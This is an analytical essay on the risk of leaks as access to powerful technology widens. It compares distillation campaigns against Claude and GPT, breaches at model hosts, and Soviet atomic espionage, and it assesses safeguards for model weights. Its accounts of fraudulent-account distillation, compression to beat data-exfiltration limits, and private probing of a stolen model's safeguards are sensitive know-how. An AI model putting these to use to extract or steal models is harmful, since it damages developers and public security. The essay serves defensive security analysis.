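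Access widened again on October 6, when Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access. No one has reported a leak through the 150 organizations that joined in June, but only four months have passed, and reporters would find no trace of an outsider quietly using a borrowed login.

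### Learning from another model's answers

A language model learns by adjusting its weights until its output resembles the examples in its training data. In distillation, those examples are a stronger model's answers. A company sends the stronger model many problems, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. A distilled model is an imperfect substitute for stolen weights because it improves only in the areas the questions covered, and the company still needs chips and a reasonably good model to begin with. AI companies also commonly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

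A model's answers are more useful for training an imitator when they include the reasoning. A new model trained on the steps of a mathematical solution can learn how to reach such results instead of copying just one. OpenAI hides its models' working record of a task, which it calls protected reasoning, from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract that record.

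In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

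According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. The Russian security magazine Xakep adds that, by Anthropic's account, people who thought they were talking to Moonshot's chatbot Kimi were reading Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept some of those conversations to train its own model. If so, Kimi's customers were unknowingly using Claude without authorization.

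OpenAI says its own case began on July 1 with a small number of requests. On July 24 and 25 it recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI then found similar prompts from over 15,000 users in all and had shut the campaign down by July 28. OpenAI says that nobody broke its encryption or got into a database, and that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. Independent researchers had meanwhile reported related weaknesses in the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not repeat their attacks after the companies responded.

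| Source of the figures | Accused | Accounts or users | Requests | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Anthropic in September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A core group linked to Moonshot AI, perhaps others | Over 4,000 | 16,000 in two days | About 4 |

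The averages in the last column come from dividing the reported totals. They may hide large differences between accounts, but four requests in two days is less than many ordinary customers would send.

### The American warning and the Chinese replies

The US government made the broadest accusation. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy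 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

They also claimed that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarizes their claim that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

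CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, suggests that Chinese developers train on stronger models' answers partly because export controls on advanced chips have left them increasingly short of computing power. Such training can save much of the research and some of the computing that went into the stronger model's abilities.

China's foreign ministry rejected the warning the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment. None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had responded when the trade publication TechInformed covered the story.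 In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether his company's models had been among the sources.

A developer can count suspicious requests on its own servers, so the totals are probably the firmest part of these accounts. The senders' identities are less certain. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking its case to people associated with Moonshot, and OpenAI did not claim that everyone involved belonged to one group. It is even harder for outsiders to establish what the senders did with the answers, because they did it on their own computers. Moonshot's denial is about how it made Kimi K3, so it could be true even if Moonshot's staff had opened every account.

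Some of the dates don't fit the most serious version of the accusations. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, eight days before the surge that OpenAI recorded, so the answers from that surge can't have helped to train the released version. Only the smaller activity from July 1 came early enough, and two weeks before release is very late in the preparation of a large model. The US government's list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 had come out early that year, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions of V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't undermine the main charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with separate figures. But both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and the government published its warning shortly before talks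 with China in which AI was likely to come up.

### Counting accounts and answers

The leak formula doesn't fit distillation, because it treats each person with access as a separate small chance of betrayal. If Anthropic is right about its February case, three companies controlled the 24,000 accounts, and each company made one decision, just as a treaty member that wants forbidden technology makes one decision for all its staff. Nobody has claimed that an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI helped, so stricter vetting of their staff would probably not have prevented the distillation.

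If a model is on public sale, the risk of distillation can grow even if the number of trusted insiders falls to ten. The risk depends on how many outsiders want to copy the model, how easily they can open accounts, and how many answers they can collect before the developer stops them. The number of answers is harder to control when the model has more customers. If a model had 200 million honest accounts, a check that caught every distiller and wrongly accused only one honest customer in 10,000 would still accuse 20,000 honest customers. If there were also 24,000 fraudulent accounts, about 45% of the accusations would be false, and the developer would have to investigate every accusation or lock out many innocent people. Among 10,000 vetted users, the same check would wrongly accuse about one person.

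A restricted program like Project Glasswing is therefore in a very different position from a public service, even after quadrupling in size. The US agencies say Moonshot drew on Fable 5, among other models, but they list no version of Mythos. This is what one would expect if restricting access prevents most distillation, though the agencies could list only what somebody had detected.

If the Discord group had five members who each sent 200 requests a day for two weeks, it collected 14,000 answers, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic says the three laboratories obtained. A small group of unauthorized users can do harm with a model directly, especially one that finds security flaws, but it can't easily copy much of the model's ability by hand.

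Approved organizations might manage distillation because some have good reason to send enormous numbers of requests. A company that scans all its software for flaws may use more of Mythos in a week than thousands of ordinary customers would, so Anthropic could infer little from unusual volume. Price would not stop such a company either. Once the free credits run out, Anthropic charges participants $125 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview writes. A billion tokens would cost $125,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts, while training a leading model from scratch may cost hundreds of millions. The risk of distillation by approved users therefore depends both on how many organizations have access and on whether any of them builds AI models or answers to a government that wants one.

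### Companies that host other people's models

Developers that withhold a model's weights from customers often still have to share them with a hosting company, because running a popular model takes more computers than many developers own. They rent computers from cloud providers or specialist firms. This gives distillers more places to send requests, and each host sees only its own part of the traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore urged developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. OpenAI worked with outside providers to close accounts in the July campaign, and said that it still had to protect the versions of its models hosted by partners as well as those it hosts itself.

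Hackers can also breach the companies that host AI models. Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. At the beginning of the month, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts and obtained payment details and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and partly built AI models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that on October 24 someone broke into an outside cloud provider that houses the company's servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. The company told the affected customers and called in investigators. Nobody has publicly identified the second intruder.

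Partly built models presumably include weights, so this route can expose the file that remote access is supposed to protect. The October 24 breach also happened at the firm that housed Fireworks' machines, and a customer could have checked Fireworks thoroughly without ever examining that firm.

As with the networks of member states, the risk of a break-in grows with the number of hosts, whether the model serves 50 organizations or 50 million people. The risk is probably much lower at a large cloud company than at a young startup that has had two breaches in a month. Wider use adds to the risk when demand forces the developer to add another host, as it eventually will for any developer short of computing power.

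## What a recipient can do with leaked technology

The number of people, firms and servers with access to a secret affects the chance of a leak, but not how much a leak helps whoever receives it. One recipient may get something it could never have made, and another may get something it would have had within weeks anyway. Measuring the difference in time gives a simple formula for one recipient:

expected months gained = P × max(0, A − D)

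P is the chance that the technology leaks to this recipient. A is the number of months the recipient would otherwise have needed to get it, whether through research, purchase or waiting for someone to publish it. D is the number of months the recipient needs to turn the leaked material into something that works. If D is longer than A, the recipient gains nothing from the leak.

The figures in this table are invented.

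| Leak | P | A | D | Months gained | Expected months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design, to a state already making plutonium | 20% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 3.0 |
| The same design, to a state 20 years from having any plutonium | 20% | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Model weights, to a rival laboratory | 40% | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2.8 |

Doubling the number of people who know the bomb design would raise P from 20% to 36%, and the expected gain of the state with plutonium from 3 months to 5.4 months. The state without plutonium would still gain nothing.

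The harm from a leak is the number of months of early possession each likely recipient gains, multiplied by the damage that recipient would do per month, and added up across all of them. For a terrorist group that would never get the technology by other means, A has no limit, and the gain lasts as long as the technology stays dangerous.

The formula leaves out leaks that are valuable for what they reveal about the owner. William Kampiles sold the Soviets the manual for an American satellite, and knowing what the satellite could photograph helped them hide things from it without having to build one themselves. Similarly, someone with a stolen copy of an AI model can search in private for ways around the safeguards on the version its developer still runs.

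### What the Soviet Union gained

Historians agree that espionage helped the Soviet bomb project but disagree about how much. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that it saved the Soviets at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to a 1995 summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. His book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, roughly two or three years after its actual test in August 1949. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans did.

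The dates don't support Haynes's claim about the time saved. Klaus Fuchs handed over his description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviets tested their copy 50 months later, which is longer than the roughly three years the Manhattan Project took. The Soviet Union had lost more than 25 million people in the war and might have needed far longer without help, but nobody can observe that case, so every estimate of the time saved is partly a guess.

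Yulii Khariton, the physicist who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, was the most prominent sceptic. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports him saying that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Khariton first asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He had some reason to defend his staff's achievement, but he may well have been right about the amount of work. Leaked information can still save time, because a team that repeats every successful experiment can skip the failures.

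Los Alamos spent a great deal on a bomb design that it had to abandon in July 1944. The design fired one piece of plutonium into another, but that spring the laboratory's scientists found that plutonium made in reactors gives off stray neutrons so quickly that the bomb would probably fizzle. They turned to implosion instead. Soviet scientists learned of the problem from Fuchs before they had any plutonium of their own to measure, as Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

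Some of the most useful information was public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked, and within days the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb's fissile material. MacKenzie thinks the report and the data Fuchs leaked together gave the Soviets the confidence to try fewer approaches at once.

### Uranium set the pace

A bomb needs both a design and the material to put in it, and whichever comes later sets the date. Suppose a country would take 60 months to design a bomb by itself and 36 months with stolen papers, but needs 48 months to make plutonium either way. The papers save 24 months of design work but bring the bomb forward by only 12.

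In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked in some way on the Soviet atomic project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union. Some of the Soviet mines used prison labor, according to The New York Review of Books. The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, first promised a bomb in 1947. The first plutonium production reactor then had to close for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

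In 1945 the Soviet physicist Yuli Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, told Khariton it had saved them a year on their first, experimental reactor. If so, this one stockpile may have saved nearly as much time as the lower estimates for the whole Soviet espionage effort, though a year saved on the reactor wasn't necessarily a year saved on the bomb.

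### Stolen papers as a check on scientists

Moscow could not simply trust what its spies sent. In 1941 Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, received a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible. He suspected a trap, and nothing came of the report for months. Beria did not trust his own scientists either. When one of them showed him some plutonium, he asked how he could know it was plutonium. After the 1949 Soviet test, he drove to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

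Copying the American bomb was a way to deal with this distrust. Khariton's team was already working on its own design, but he and Kurchatov chose the one they knew would work. Kurchatov showed the stolen papers to very few people. He used them to steer the others, who admired his intuition or assumed a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. Such secrecy makes a leak less useful, because most of the people doing the work never see the documents.

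A leak may pass on a mistake, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept called the classical Super, which the Americans later gave up. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and showed the material to only one. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, thought of a different design, and the Soviet Union tested his version first, in August 1953.

Even a small time saving can matter if it comes at the right moment. Haynes says that Stalin gave three reasons for approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and one was that the Soviet bomb made an American nuclear response less likely. The invasion began ten months after the Soviet test, so delaying the test by a year would have removed that reason. Stalin's other two reasons would still have applied. They were the Communist victory in China and an American speech that excluded South Korea from the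 area under direct US protection.

### Skill that documents leave out

The Soviets could not copy the bomb quickly, partly because much of the skill needed to build it was never written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that if all the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to partly reinvent them.

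MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence starts with the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could solve its theoretical problems. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical matters such as how to cast explosives without bubbles. American weapons designers they interviewed in the late 1980s and after said that a newcomer took five years to become useful, and that even their best computer programs left out important physics. The United States then had between 50 and 70 fully experienced designers.

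Britain's first atomic bomb is the best test of what a recipient can do, because Britain had both the documents and the people. Members of the British Mission wrote down what they remembered of Los Alamos, with much help from Klaus Fuchs, who remembered it well because he had been spying for the Soviet Union. Britain still took five years to build what was meant to be a copy. The team had to repeat experiments whose numerical results had stayed in America. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the mold, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

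Pakistan reportedly received a proven bomb design from China and then needed several years to master implosion. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis thinks the design had a "minimal effect" on Pakistan's speed. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" that rarely stops a determined state.

MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The programs had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so their length doesn't show how long the design took. The designers he interviewed had reason to stress skill, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and most had worked only on sophisticated weapons. When he wrote, every country's first test also seemed to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a later exception, with an explosion so small that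 most experts considered it a partial failure. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite having access to the Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately tried something different.

A simple bomb may need much less skill. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design, though nobody built it (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). If three newcomers could do that, a stolen design for a simple bomb saves a capable state little time, and the state still has to complete the harder steps. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) accept in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take shortcuts might make a crude device fairly quickly.

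### Anthrax and fighter aircraft

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to small changes in handling, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in the next. Even the Soviet Union took years to get anthrax production working at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, although it could send instructions and experienced staff. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon and turned to nerve gas. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses management, because people learn these skills by working together for years, which is difficult in a program that hides from inspectors and keeps its staff apart.

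Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), extend the argument to conventional weapons. Before the First World War, Germany soon matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought. China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has many more interacting parts, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together lies in the experience of organizations rather than in files a hacker could take.

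In a published exchange later that year, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh questioned how far this argument reaches. A rival that wants to keep American aircraft away from its coast needs fighters and missiles good enough for that, and a stolen file may help it get them even if it never builds an F-22. A thief can also use the plans to look for weaknesses in the original. In addition, complexity may protect some technologies much better than others, and software is the obvious candidate for an exception.

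### Weights that run as they are

Writing before model weights were a concern, MacKenzie contrasted software with nuclear weapons, which depend on tacit knowledge. A program is much easier to copy than to write, but there is no reason to expect tacit knowledge to be easier to re-create than it was to create. Model weights, like software, are much easier to copy than to create.

| Leaked material | Recipient | Time until it worked |
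|---|---|---|
| Description of the plutonium bomb, 1945 | Soviet Union | About four years |
| Knowledge of the same bomb, with people who had worked on it | Britain | About five years |
| Tested bomb design | Pakistan | Several years |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Anyone with a suitable computer | Days |

In the formula, D for weights is close to zero. A recipient still needs computing power to use the weights, roughly as the Soviet Union needed uranium to use its design. But chips are sold in most countries and can be rented by the hour, and running a model takes far fewer of them than training it did. A state under strict export controls might run a stolen leading model for a few thousand analysts, which would be enough for espionage or sabotage, but not for a whole economy.

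Some training methods are tricks that an employee could explain to a competitor in a conversation, and such a leak could save months of experiments. Others are more like the skills of the bomb designers, such as knowing why a training run on thousands of chips has begun to fail. AI companies pay heavily to hire each other's researchers, which suggests that documents alone are not enough. Physicists in the 1930s also hired people with experience of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Dennis notes that the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the machine, because publications did not tell a newcomer enough to build one.

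This protection may not last. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, worked only for technicians with "golden hands" until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Much of the skill of training models is likewise going into freely available software. A stolen model that writes and corrects code could speed this up by supplying some of the expertise the recipient lacks.

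### How long a leaked model stays ahead

Most people who want a powerful model without its owner's permission have a legal alternative, which is to wait until an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) is equally good. For them, A is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These figures are about a year old, and one major release can change them. In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos within six to 12 months. That is a reasonable upper figure for the gap, although it covers all competitors, not only those that publish their weights. The LLaMA leak is consistent with this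 range. Meta released Llama 2, a better model, four and a half months after the leak, so people who used the leaked copy gained at most that much time.

The gap for a stolen model could be longer. Estimates of the lag can compare only models that outsiders can test, but a developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it. A thief inside the company could take it the day training ends. The estimates also average over many abilities, and open models may be much further behind in a dangerous specialty than in general knowledge. Some open models may also have improved partly through distillation, so the lag could grow if developers learned to prevent distillation.

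A short lag reduces the expected loss more than proportionally, because the secret has less time to leak and each leak is worth less. Suppose a model stays ahead of public ones for W months and leaks at a steady rate of λ per month, the number of people multiplied by their monthly leak rate. A leak in month m gains the recipient W − m months. Averaging over all possible dates for the first leak gives

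expected months gained = W − (1 − e^(−λW)) / λ

When the risk is small, the expected loss is approximately λW²/2, so doubling the lead quadruples it. The table uses the Los Alamos rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year.

| Months ahead of public models | 1,000 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 | 0.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 | 1.6 months | 4.9 months |

A project of 4,000 people whose model stays ahead for three months loses about as much from leaks as a project of 1,000 people whose model stays ahead for six months. The number of people therefore matters much less for a model that others will soon match than for a bomb design that remains dangerous for decades. If governments stopped companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, others would take longer to catch up and every leak would matter more.

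### When a few months matter

For most uses, a leaked model that puts its recipient a few months ahead does little harm. Someone who wants a chatbot to write offensive jokes or fraudulent messages can already get a passable one, and a better one would change little.

Finding flaws in software is different, because attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos at first because of this race. If defenders need six months to repair their systems and a criminal group gets the weights two months in, the group has four months to attack unrepaired systems. After the repairs, the weights are much less useful to it.

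For biological weapons, the value of delay depends on how governments and companies use it. A leaked model that could guide a novice through the laboratory steps that Ouagrham-Gormley considers very hard to learn would be dangerous immediately, and one successful attack could do serious harm. If an open model with the same ability arrives six months later, the leak has only brought the danger forward. A six-month delay is still valuable if DNA suppliers use it to learn to screen their orders, or if the warning persuades developers not to publish such a model.

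A leaked model might also help its recipient build the next one. Suppose a laboratory steals a model that doubles the speed of its research, and public models catch up six months later. The laboratory has done a year's work in that time, and it keeps the six-month gain even though the stolen model is no longer better than public ones. The doubling is an assumption, and the laboratory would need enough chips to run the stolen model alongside its own experiments, which a rich competitor or a state could manage but a Discord group could not.

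## Sharing with more people while leaking less

A project can admit more people without losing more to leaks if it makes each person less likely to leak, or each leak less harmful. While the risk is small, the expected loss is roughly

N × p × t × H

where N, p and t are the people, leak rate and years of the leak formula, and H is the harm that one leak does. Each common safeguard acts mainly on one or two of these terms, and nearly all of them cost something.

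| Safeguard | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and continued checks | p | Constant screening, good people turned away |
| Compartmentalization | N for each part of the secret, and H | Slower work, repeated effort, accidents |
| Two-person approval | p | Delay, and approval by habit |
| Remote use instead of copies | H, and the number of places to rob | Computing power, dependence on the host |
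| Marked copies | p, through fear of discovery | Little, but they can't undo a leak |
| Limits on outgoing data | The chance that a thief inside the system gets the whole file | Awkward research |

### Checking people

Vetting keeps out people who seem likely to leak, and later checks are meant to identify those whose debts, grievances or loyalties have changed. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected material. In almost 40% of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. If managers had acted on every warning in time, p, the chance that any one person leaks, would have fallen by up to 40%, and a project could have included up to two-thirds more people at the same risk. The real gain would be smaller, because some warnings presumably came after the first theft, and many honest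 employees behave oddly too.

Because spies are rare, it takes many screenings to find one. RAND recommends screening everyone with access to a model's weights every six months, which means 2,000 screenings a year for 1,000 people. At the rate of spying at Los Alamos, there would be one new spy for every 6,900 screenings, and at the rate for Americans with clearances, one for every 5.6 million. The checks may do more good by deterring spying than by catching spies. RAND finds it unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but reports that at least some of them deter it.

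In a joint project, each state usually vets its own citizens, as Britain vetted Fuchs. Adding states may therefore raise both p and N, unless every member lets foreigners investigate its scientists.

### The price of compartments

General Groves's rule that people should know only what their jobs required left most Manhattan Project workers with little to leak, but it also antagonized some scientists. Edward Condon, the physicist who was Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, partly because he thought the security rules were hampering the work. Another physicist, Richard Feynman, later described a more dangerous result at Oak Ridge. Workers there did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium, and they were storing enough of it that it might have set one off. Los Alamos had to insist on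 explaining the physics to them.

Groves claimed in his memoirs that the rule made the project more efficient by keeping people at their own tasks. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, blamed it for delaying the bomb. Both men held grudges, and the project can't be rerun without the rule to see who was right. The Soviet project is a clearer case of duplicated effort, since its director let most of his scientists work out results he already had from spies.

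Withholding intelligence can get people killed. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, and it soon learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001, and both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission objected that the need-to-know rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also thought that agencies considered the risk of disclosing information but neglected the risk of withholding it. But the wider sharing that followed also gave Manning access to the files she leaked.

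Anyone who runs a model needs all its weights, so AI developers can divide up only the knowledge of how they built it. But many researchers and engineers need that knowledge to improve the model. RAND notes that a model's architecture, its basic structure, is small enough for one engineer to memorize and take elsewhere.

### Two people for one file

Two-person approval multiplies p by the chance that a second person lets a dishonest request through. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one version, in which an employee who needs a model's weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve. The permission expires automatically.

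Suppose 50 people can reach the weights for ten years, and each leaks at the Los Alamos rate. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. If each request needs a colleague's approval, and colleagues unknowingly approve one dishonest request in five, the chance falls to 3%. If the leaker needs a willing accomplice, it is about 1% at most.

The benefit depends on the one-in-five figure, which is invented. People approve requests from friends by habit, and an intruder who controls two accounts needs no accomplice. The rule is also useless if an administrator can bypass it. Security staff therefore want delays as well. At the second-highest of RAND's security levels, a change to the code that guards the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder can't propose and approve it overnight.

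### Marks and slow exits

Remote use lowers H because the host can close a leaked account, but members then compete for the host's computing power and depend on its goodwill. If people must have copies, the owner can mark each one differently, as Mistral marked the model that a customer's employee leaked, so that a published file can be traced to the member who received it. Marks deter only people who fear discovery. They don't stop a recipient from using the file in secret, and two members who compare their copies may find the marks.

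Limiting how much data can leave a server makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. In RAND's example, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would increase the time needed to copy the LLaMA files from 98 minutes to 67 years. Compression weakens this protection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft (2026)* reports shrinking weights well over sixteenfold with little loss, by dropping the usual requirement that the compressed model run efficiently. A thief doesn't need that efficiency because he can decompress the file after stealing it.

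The number of people with access matters even if all of them are honest, because an intruder could take over their accounts. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. A dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, or about five years if it were compressed sixteenfold. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy the compressed file in less than six weeks. Fifty full quotas would release 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the total that the same passage suggests for a model of that size. The specialists RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

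### RAND's 38 routes and five levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Others, such as a military takeover of the building, are attacks only a government could carry out.

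Only five of the 38 routes fall under recruiting or planting people, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired. The specialists agreed that insiders, who can also help with many of the other routes, are a major danger. But cutting the number of employees does not fix a flaw in the access software or stop a wiretap. Strong defenses against one route do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one route that works.

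RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, two-person approval, six-monthly screening |
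| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Weights on separate machines, data limits built into hardware, about 100 security staff |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defense |

In 2024 RAND judged that the fifth level could not yet be reached, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more at each higher one. A few thought the third level would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

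Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights is central to the third level. Under RAND's benchmark, 100 people can run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. At the Los Alamos rate, cutting the number of people who can copy a file from 1,000 to 20 reduces the ten-year risk of a leak from 94% to 6%. Some specialists insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or not worth the drawbacks.

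RAND's compromise is to let many people use the weights through software that never shows them the file. But popular tools for finding faults in models and studying how they work inside need to read the weights in full, so some safety research would have to move to an isolated room. The highest security level is even more restrictive. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an important system that has broken down.

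### What developers promise

Anthropic's 2025 report describes its security in unusual detail. The company launched Claude Opus 4 that May under a standard called ASL-3, with more than 100 new security controls. These included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic called the data limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% in RAND's third level. Outside companies that run its models must have equivalent protections.

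The standard does not cover state-backed hackers who specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's reason is that testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". That may have been reasonable for a 2025 model, but it would be a poor reason to make the same exception in a joint project set up because its models matter to governments.

The standard also excludes the insiders who matter most. It covers threats from employees without access to the systems that process weights, but not from those who have or can request that access, or from anyone working for a foreign state. Fuchs and Hall would both have been excluded. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes. Two-person approval still applies to everyone, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough to stop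 the excluded insiders.

Other developers have published less. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* finds that some commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, apparently not counting LLaMA and the Mistral model, which leaked through people with lawful copies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes one developer that promises strong access controls and internal compartmentalization, but only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The review gave that developer no marks for measurable security targets because it had set no numerical ones.

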